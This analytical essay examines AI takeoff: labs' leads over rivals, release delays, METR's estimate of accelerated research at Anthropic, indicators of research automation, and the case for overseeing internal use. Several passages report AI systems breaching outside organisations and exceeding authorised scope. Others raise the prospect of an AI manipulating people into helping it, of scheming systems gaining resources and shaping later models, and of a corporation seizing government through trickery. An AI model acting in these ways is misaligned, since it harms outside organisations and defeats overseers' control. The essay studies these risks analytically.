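*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which Kokotajlo posted around January 2021, withdraws a central part of his earlier argument ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused the number of secret ideas a leader has with the time its rivals need to catch up. In the example, the leader's 120 secret discoveries put it a month and a half ahead, because the other laboratories make 80 a month. If everybody starts working ten times faster, the others make 800 a month, and the same 120 discoveries give a lead of four or five days. The leader can regain its month and a half only by accumulating secret discoveries ten times faster as well.

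He compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Projects that each rely on their own discoveries likewise keep the same lag in time. If 90% of the leading car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot. Published research and AI research tools that everyone can buy act like this wind. A leader that keeps its best AI to itself gets a push that its rivals don't, so internal deployment matters a great deal to this argument.

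Kokotajlo kept part of the conclusion. He still thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, and that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff could probably gain a decisive advantage. He imagined the corporation taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than by fighting it.

Leaks may also not become more frequent as research speeds up. If rivals learn the leader's secrets through a serious leak every two years, the leader now makes two years' worth of progress between leaks. With research ten times faster, it would make 20 years' worth at today's pace. When a reader raised a similar point, Kokotajlo agreed that it probably makes a decisive lead more likely than in earlier periods of acceleration. He wasn't sure that it outweighs the automatic shrinking of leads, and nobody has measured either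 effect.

### A four-month lead at ten times the pace

Suppose one laboratory is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and its AI then makes progress ten times faster. In four months at that pace, the laboratory would make as much progress as it used to make in 40. The table shows how much of this lead remains under different assumptions about the rival. All the figures are illustrative.

| What happens | Lead, in months of progress at the former pace | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
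|---|---|---|
| Nobody has sped up yet | 4 | 4 months |
| The leader speeds up, and the rival does the same four months later | 40 | 4 months |
| The leader has sped up for four months, and the rival never does | 40 | 40 months |
| Both speed up at the same time | 4 | 12 days |
| The rival speeds up four months late, then steals the leader's work from a month ago | 10 | 1 month |
| The rival speeds up four months late, then the leader pauses for two months | 20 | 2 months |

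Forty months is roughly the time between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the summer of 2026, so the leader would be using something like a 2026 model while its rival had GPT-4. But it is only a ninth of the 30 years in Kokotajlo's argument. By his reckoning, a laboratory would need a three-year lead if progress were ten times as fast as before, and a four-month lead would be enough only if progress were about a hundred times as fast. AI has moved faster than most technologies, so 40 months of progress in AI may matter more than 40 months in shipbuilding, though there is no agreed way to convert one into the other.

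The tenfold pace is also a generous assumption. In *AI 2027*, a research multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster, so four months would produce about 20 months of progress at the normal pace.

Theft would probably do more damage to a leader in AI than it did to the Manhattan Project. Soviet scientists with stolen designs still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, but thieves who copy a model can run it as soon as they have enough chips. If that model does most of the leader's research, the thieves can use it to do the same kind of research.

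A two-month pause for safety uses up half of a four-month lead, however fast everyone is moving. A laboratory that is only a few weeks ahead would fall behind if it paused that long, unless its rivals paused too. Kokotajlo has since worked on this problem. In an interview with Lawfare, he discussed *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence in which the United States and China are very open with each other about their AI research, so that neither feels it must race. If the plan worked, a leader could slow down more safely, but would have to give up much of the secrecy that protects its lead.

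### How far behind are the followers?

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. These models are therefore a good guide to how soon the public gets abilities that the leading developers already had. Epoch AI has measured how far they lag behind the leaders in general ability, and its *Open-weight models* links to a later estimate for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The GLM models in the table come from the Chinese company Z.ai.

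| Follower and ability | Period or model date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | June 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, long attacks on simulated networks | June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of four months is low. For each day, Epoch AI matched the best open-weight model with the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the average lag grows to six months. Open-weight models also trailed the leading models by 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI says the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which makes that gap about seven months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests too, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones.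 However, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations used different tests. AISI also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was still significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

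A trailing laboratory's model can be dangerous or profitable even when a better one exists. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid growth (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). A lead of a few months therefore matters most in direct contests, where being slightly better than an opponent decides the outcome.

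A foreign government would care more about the gap between countries. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The leading American companies are closer to one another. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held first place on the index for 352 days. From then until June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks each.

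That figure understates how long a company stays ahead, because many companies replace their own leading models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Some changes at the top were also too small to distinguish from measurement error.

### How long do laboratories hold models back?

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Suppose two companies start selling equally good models on the same day, but one finished in January and the other in May. The index would show a tie, although the first company had four extra months to use its model privately. The time between a model's first internal use and its public release is a *release delay*, and it can be long even when the gap between laboratories is short.

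Outsiders rarely know when internal use began, so the cases from 2026 give only minimum delays.

- **Claude Mythos Preview.** METR tested an early version in March, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations but didn't put it on general sale. If its nearest public equivalent was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, the delay was at least ten weeks.
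- **GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI was already discussing the unreleased model's hacking abilities on 7 August, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). It began the release on 3 September, at least 27 days after it had a model to assess. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so for that ability the delay continued after the release.
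- **GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI planned to release this model in October but shelved it after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The model existed by late September at the latest, and the report gave no new release date.

A further sign of such delays is that OpenAI published mathematical results in October 2026 from a model it hadn't released.

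Adding ten weeks to a lag of four to seven months puts open-weight developers roughly six to nine months behind the best internal model. This calculation doesn't work for rival laboratories, because they have unreleased models too. Anthropic's ten weeks with Mythos Preview, for example, did not put it ten weeks ahead of every rival. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale on 23 April, and AISI counted both models' gains in hacking ability among the largest it had seen.

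A long delay before release doesn't always mean that a laboratory spends that time using the model to speed up its own research, because it can also restrict internal use. In August, for example, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls.

### Reasons to release and reasons to withhold

A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue, and its customers have alternatives. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Few people would pay nearly twice as much for Claude if it weren't better. Kokotajlo also points out that a reputation for being ahead attracts investors and talented staff, and that more users can mean more data.

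Safety is the clearest reason to withhold a model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. Secrecy also prevents distillation, in which rivals train their own models on a public model's answers. A shortage of chips is a third reason. By Inference Magazine's rough guess, serving customers already takes about 60% of a laboratory's computing power, and serving a very large model could take more than the laboratory can spare.

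A company can avoid much of this conflict by selling a weaker version of its best model, as the fictional OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini. The product only has to be a little better than the best rival product, so the company can keep its stronger model internal until a rival releases something better. Because a different company takes the lead every couple of months, commercial pressure would normally lead a company to release a strong model within months rather than years.

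Government money could remove that pressure, and so could a safety problem serious enough to stop every leading company from releasing its best model. Such a safety problem would increase the laboratories' lead over the public, but not their leads over one another.

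## How far have gains inside laboratories run ahead of effects outside?

A stronger private model matters most to the pace-first argument if it makes the next model arrive sooner. Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on the companies' own accounts of whether that was happening. That November, METR published its findings from eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the closest look any outside group has publicly described.

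### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their caution that the true rate could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

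The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Some of this speedup is visible only inside the company. Three of the models had finished training between July and October and were still unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Before METR added the newest internal models, the estimate was about 1.7. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in the trend.

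Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't one of them. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Staff told METR that most of this comes from AI assisting people, and little from AI working alone.

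The public can't check that 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

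Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself has doubts about the measurement. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. Even so, a figure of about two from outsiders with access to internal data is better evidence than anything the companies had published about themselves.

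Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August, the company reported that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

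In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model, while the filing relies on Anthropic's expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The filing is therefore partly a forecast, and weaker evidence than METR's estimate that a doubling has already happened.

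### Is this what *AI 2027* forecast?

Mowshowitz considers a twofold speed-up to be several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. The comparison is inexact, because the scenario's research multiplier excludes progress from adding chips, while METR's figure covers all progress.

The speedup in algorithmic progress can be roughly estimated from the overall pace. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old pace. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of normal progress to extra chips, which contribute 0.5 whether or not AI helps with research. Better algorithms must then supply the other 1.3, which is 2.6 times their usual 0.5. The table repeats the calculation for METR's low and high figures, again assuming an 80% share for AI.

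| Anthropic's pace, compared with before October 2025 | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Implied research multiplier | When the fictional OpenBrain reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 2.6 | Shortly before January 2027 |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 | Just after March 2027 |

On METR's best estimate, Anthropic is roughly on the scenario's schedule and perhaps slightly ahead, but on the low figure it is more than half a year behind. The conversion slightly understates the multiplier because it assumes AI gave no help in the earlier period.

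This is faster than many specialists expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Even Kokotajlo had come to expect slower progress than in his own scenario, *AI 2027*. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that he had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *AI 2027* reaches a similar milestone in March 2027.

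Under the test that Cunningham and colleagues proposed, progress runs away only if each gain in ability is enough to produce another at least as large, so a doubled pace alone doesn't show that this has begun. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

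### Why doesn't eight times the code mean eight times the research?

Claude writes 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its products and research systems. That share may be the best-known sign of automation, but it is a poor measure of how much faster people work. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours of a 40-hour week writing code. If AI wrote all of it instantly, its share of her code would be 100%, but she would still need 30 hours to do a week's work, so she would be only a third faster.

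Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold figure may still imply a large gain in research as a whole. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, instant coding would let her finish only twice as many projects and so write only twice as much code. To write eight times as much, she must either have spent at least seven eighths of her time coding beforehand or have switched to projects that need far more code. Kwa works through several standard economic models and finds that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output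 in all of them. He notes that others at METR disagree.

His result depends on each line of code being as useful and concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful. When code becomes easier to write, people use it for jobs that weren't worth doing before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic says the work would otherwise not have happened, so it was probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's normal output. A commenter on Kwa's note described a similar pattern in product development, where easier coding lets people test more ideas but they find good ones about as often as before.

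More code also creates more work for the people who check it. Human review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic now has Claude do some of the reviewing, and calculates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Staff's own estimates of their productivity gains are even higher than the code figures. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse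 questions and framing.

People can also misjudge their own speed. A commenter in a LessWrong thread by wunan distrusts self-reports because of an earlier METR trial, from 2025, in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. AI coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people may be no better at judging how fast they work.

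A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be real. If AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and the remaining 45%, such as waiting for experiments, takes as long as before, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast.

### Which research tasks can AI do?

A list of the tasks that make up AI research might show more than the volume of code. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a first version, with over sixty tasks in six categories. One group of tasks, for example, consists of watching a training run, noticing when something goes wrong and getting the run working again. Epoch AI's researchers rate how far current AI automates each task on this scale:

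| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Gives occasional help, such as looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, under supervision |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI stresses. The list might also become outdated, because future AI systems may not need to do everything human researchers do, such as writing memos for one another.

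Anthropic used this scale for its R&D Automation Index. In August 2026, Claude worked at level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", on 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. AI worked at level 3 or above on more than 90% of that work and at level 5 on none of it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

An agent based on Claude, not people, made the ratings behind the rise from 1% to 26%. It classified 15,000 tasks from a sample of Anthropic staff's work records, as TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* explains. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work. If Claude overrates its contribution by the same amount every month, the trend would still be informative, but a newer version might overrate it more than an older one.

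The index also doesn't measure speed. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Help at level 3 would add to that, though the index can't show by how much. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are as easy to automate as the ones Claude already leads, which seems unlikely if companies automate the easiest tasks first.

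Anthropic's experiments suggest which tasks are easy for AI. In one, a model must speed up code that trains a small AI system, while still passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of four times.

A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weak AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the performance gap between models trained with poor supervision and models trained on correct answers. Claude-based agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also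 didn't work cleanly on full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models to suggest a next step without seeing what came later. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's actual next step in 64% of cases. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. Because Anthropic picked moments where researchers had gone wrong, the experiment can show that Claude is improving but not that its judgement is better than a researcher's.

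In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the company's research priorities.

The technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results less favourably in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reading the company's data on real research tasks as flat. His reading is compatible with METR's finding, since Anthropic is a different company and its index measures well-specified tasks. But it is a reason not to assume that every leading laboratory has doubled its pace, or that better scores on well-specified tasks bring equal progress on vague ones.

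### Businesses, software and jobs

Outside the laboratories, the best-known American measure of AI use is the Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses. Until late 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then began asking about AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the share jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording. The share has since risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). This later rise is more meaningful because the question stayed the same.

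At that pace, half of American businesses would use AI in a little under five years. Adoption may well speed up, but the survey would still measure only how many firms use AI, not how much they have changed. It also counts a bakery with six employees the same as a large bank.

Use varies even more between countries. In 2025, Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of the population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Per working-age person, Singapore therefore used Claude 23 times as much as Nigeria. These figures partly reflect Claude's popularity in each country, but other technologies have also spread first in rich countries.

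Outside effects should appear soonest in software, since programmers were among the first to adopt AI. The Next Web reports that Claude Code alone produces 4.5% of all public changes to code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. But programmers can write code faster without making more products that people want. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, while its models improve only about twice as fast, so the amount of code is probably a poor guide to results elsewhere.

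The employment data are harder to interpret. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen follow American payroll records by age and occupation. In an August 2026 update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Workers as a whole have seen no similar shortfall. If AI caused the gap among young workers, it had already begun to change who gets hired, even though most firms reported not using AI.

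The cause is disputed. Many of the exposed jobs are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of new computer technology, and that the shift had begun before AI was in wide use. Their data are more than a year old and can't rule out an effect on a small group such as young programmers. AI may explain part of the 19% gap, but it would be unwise to attribute all of it to AI.

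### Effects that needed no customers

A laboratory can also affect the outside world without selling anything. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

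The AI reached these organisations without their having to adopt it, which supports the pace-first camp's point that harm doesn't require wide use. But the victims kept operating, and the companies could still stop their models and tighten their controls. The incidents show that a laboratory's containment can fail, but they fall far short of showing that an AI that gets out could overcome serious opposition.

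### Is a gap opening?

A gap between gains inside the laboratory and effects outside has probably opened at Anthropic since late 2025. The company's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, while the share of American businesses using AI has risen by half a percentage point a month. Nobody can say how wide the gap is, because the first figure measures a change in the speed of improvement and the second measures how many firms use AI at all.

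Several popular figures can't show that gains inside laboratories have run ahead of effects outside. AI's share of Anthropic's code would stay near 100% whether research went twice or ten times as fast, so it doesn't measure research speed. The 12-fold gain in the staff polls mostly reflects how AI feels to use. Outside the laboratory, the Census figures jumped from 10% to 18% because the survey question changed, and the Stanford series could reflect a rapid effect of AI or hardly any, depending on how much of the change AI caused.

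Anthropic's revenue grew roughly thirteenfold in a year, so some customers outside the laboratories are also taking up AI very quickly, even if most firms are not. On Naam's reading, OpenAI's research tasks show that the evidence for faster progress comes mainly from a single company.

Both camps expected some gap, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view is consistent with laboratories speeding up while hospitals remain slow. The harder question for them is whether private gains can affect people who haven't adopted AI, and computer security offers early evidence. In its first weeks of use with selected organisations, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Anthropic says the main difficulty now is repairing flaws, which the software's owners can't do fast enough.

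## How would outsiders detect a change that stayed inside a laboratory?

METR could estimate Anthropic's research pace only because Anthropic let METR's researchers in. If the pace-first view is right, public statistics such as growth, employment and the share of firms using AI may look ordinary until a laboratory is close to decisive power.

Output figures might even miss some of the activity itself. A reader of Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggested, and Kokotajlo agreed, that an AI system carrying out its own projects might pay for very little, for example by manipulating people into helping it for nothing. Gross world product mostly counts what people buy and sell, so it would include hardly any of this activity.

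### Is the pace-first view testable?

A forecast that fits both a boom and a flat economy can be tested, but one year of ordinary growth is almost no evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster thinks that ordinary growth next year is 95% likely if the diffusion-first view is right and 90% likely if the pace-first view is right. If growth is ordinary, someone who started at 50% should move to about 51% for the diffusion-first view. Ten more such years would together provide meaningful evidence.

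The pace-first view does make predictions about other things, however:

- Research uplift keeps rising as models improve. Several years of much better models with no rise in uplift would count against the view.
- Progress doesn't depend closely on customers. If the companies with the most users always improved fastest, even when their rivals had as many chips, Narayanan and Kapoor's account would look better.
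- Laboratories give AI researchers more and more computing power, even when customers would pay well for it.
- The best internal models get further ahead of the public ones.
- Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates without a matching increase in staff.

A growing gap between internal and public models is the least certain of these, because a company could sell its best model and still get more out of it than its customers do. The view would also be wrong if growth reached 9% a year while people still did most AI research, because weaker AI would then have changed the economy before any laboratory did anything decisive.

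These are tests only if forecasters attach dates to them. No result could disprove "research uplift will rise eventually," but the research multipliers in *AI 2027* could prove wrong within months. In their joint essay in Asterisk, authors from both camps called for measures that would show which of their two futures was coming before it arrived, and wrote that they were working on some together.

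### Five indicators and their faults

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and the effects of that change. Several concern research speed, chips and staff. The table adds company valuations and the gap between internal and public models.

| Indicator | What a large change could show | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
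| Research uplift | AI is speeding up AI research | The company, and any evaluators it lets in |
| Share of chips used for internal research | AI researchers have become worth more to the company than extra customers | The company |
| Gap between internal and public models | Outsiders are judging AI by outdated systems | The company, and testers with early access |
| Company valuation | Investors expect far larger profits | Everyone, once the shares trade publicly |
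| Number of research staff | AI is replacing researchers | The company, though LinkedIn gives a rough count |

Research uplift is the most relevant of these measures and the hardest to measure. Staff surveys are easy to run but subjective, and Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it, so their answers leave out the time they save on it. A randomised trial, in which some people work with AI and others without, is more objective but covers a set of tasks rather than a whole company.

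Evaluators can instead track how much computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score. If that amount starts falling faster, research may have sped up, but larger training runs can produce the same pattern. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind current language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and, without any new invention, 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

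The share of chips used for research can stay constant while the amount of research grows greatly. If a company doubles its stock of chips and keeps using 40% of them for research, its research gets twice as much computing power. If better software also cuts the computing power each AI researcher needs to a third, the company can run six times as many, and the share is still 40%. Outsiders would need to know the total number of chips as well as the share, and companies keep both secret. In 2024, many stopped disclosing even the computing power used for their training runs.

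A gap between internal and public models may reflect a safety problem or a shortage of chips rather than a plan to keep the best AI private. A small gap can also be misleading, because two copies of the same model can have the same test scores but very different powers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request. Companies may also let internal systems change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

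Kokotajlo accepted that the market value of AI companies is a better measure than gross world product, because investors look ahead. But investors can't test unreleased models either. Anthropic's valuation fell by a quarter within a week in October 2026 without any sign that its research had slowed. Share prices also reflect the profits shareholders expect to keep, so a government takeover of a laboratory might bring decisive power closer and still make the shares worth much less.

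A laboratory's headcount could rise for years while AI automates more of its research. If AI lets each researcher finish more projects, the company may want to hire more researchers. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so headcount might fall only when full automation is very close. A fall could also just mean that the company had run short of money.

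Most of these indicators measure automation that has already happened. They could also barely move at the most important stage, when a small increase in automation allows much faster research. Under Amdahl's law, raising the automated share of the work from 95% to 99% raises the limit on research speed from 20 to 100 times the old pace.

Companies collect nearly all the data themselves, and they might understate automation for fear of government intervention or overstate it to impress investors. It is also unclear what anyone should do when a measure reaches a given value. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that companies have not said which values of their published automation figures would make them limit their use of AI.

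### Reading one year's figures

Suppose a scenario team, which writes detailed forecasts like *AI 2027*, is looking back on a year in which research uplift at the leading laboratory tripled from 1.5 to 4.5, while the share of American firms using AI rose from 22% to 25%. These figures and the probabilities below are illustrative.

The team would first ask how the laboratory had measured its uplift. If the figure of 4.5 comes from staff reports about their own work, research as a whole may have sped up much less. If outside evaluators confirmed the figure and it covers all algorithmic progress, the overall pace has a little more than doubled, from 1.25 to 2.75 times normal. This calculation uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that extra chips supply half of normal progress.

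The team would then return to the four steps of the argument about laboratories. At the start of the year, it gave each step a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones did, so the whole argument had about a 24% chance. The first step is that AI makes research several times faster. The team judges that such a year is three times as likely if this step holds as if it doesn't, so the odds for the step rise from 7:3 to 21:3, or about 88%.

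The adoption figure is relevant to the second step, that the laboratory can manage without inputs that only wide use can supply. Few additional firms adopted AI, so new customers can't explain the acceleration. But existing customers may have used AI much more and supplied more money and data, as seems to have happened with Anthropic in 2026. The team therefore treats the year's events as modest evidence for the second step, one and a half times as likely if it holds as if it fails, and raises its probability from 70% to 78%.

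Neither figure shows that a company can turn better AI into decisive power, or that it can do so before others respond. I therefore leave those two steps at 70%, and my estimate for the whole argument rises from 24% to 33%. I think this is about the right change for such a striking year, though someone who already thought those two steps were likely would end up much higher.

To test the argument, the team should also lower its estimate after a year in which models get much better but uplift doesn't rise. If such a year is three times as likely when the first step fails as when it holds, the team should lower its probability for that step from 70% to 44%, and for the whole argument from 24% to 15%.

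The team should also bring forward its dates for automated research by more than its dates for faster economic growth. Before changing its view of the last two steps, it would want to know whether rival laboratories had also sped up, and whether officials or generals had started relying on the leading laboratory's unreleased system. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept one such year, since laboratories adopt AI unusually quickly. They would find it much harder to explain two more triplings while adoption elsewhere stayed flat, because they expect a lack of real-world data to slow progress.

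### The case for overseeing internal use

Many company safety policies have focused on testing a model before its public release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this is too late. Such tests suit cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer, but a powerful AI system can endanger outsiders while it is still in the laboratory. Thieves might steal it, or employees might misuse it. Even during training, the system might pursue unintended goals and sabotage research or copy itself to other computers.

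Theft is a particular problem because thieves can take a model's trained parameters for as long as the company stores them, even if the company has stopped its staff from using the model. METR therefore wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also recommends stronger security, monitoring of internal AI, public rules for deciding when to build larger models, and better protection for whistleblowers. It still considers tests before release necessary, and accepts that too much openness can make a model easier to steal.

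*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives another reason to expect more internal use. AI researchers are among a laboratory's scarcest and most valuable workers, so the first company to automate their work can pull further ahead. It may then release less to keep its rivals from learning what it has.

The Apollo report concentrates on two dangers. One is that a company might unknowingly entrust its research to a scheming AI system, one that secretly pursues its own goals. The system could use its position to gain more resources and influence the design of later models. The other is that rapid progress inside a company could let the company accumulate power unnoticed, until it could disrupt democratic institutions. This second danger is very close to the claim that AI used only inside laboratories could transform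 the world.

Stix and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, since any one of them might fail:

- tests for scheming before internal use begins, with controls to match the results
- rules on which employees and AI systems may use a model, and for what
- a technical team to monitor internal use and a separate board to supervise it
- reports on a model's abilities and safeguards to selected staff and government agencies before internal use
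- emergency plans agreed with governments

The report suggests that governments could offer companies energy and better security in return for information. This might work better than appealing to companies' conscience, but it would also make governments more dependent on the companies' success. The report describes how things could go wrong but not how often they would, and it acknowledges that outsiders know very little about how companies use AI internally.

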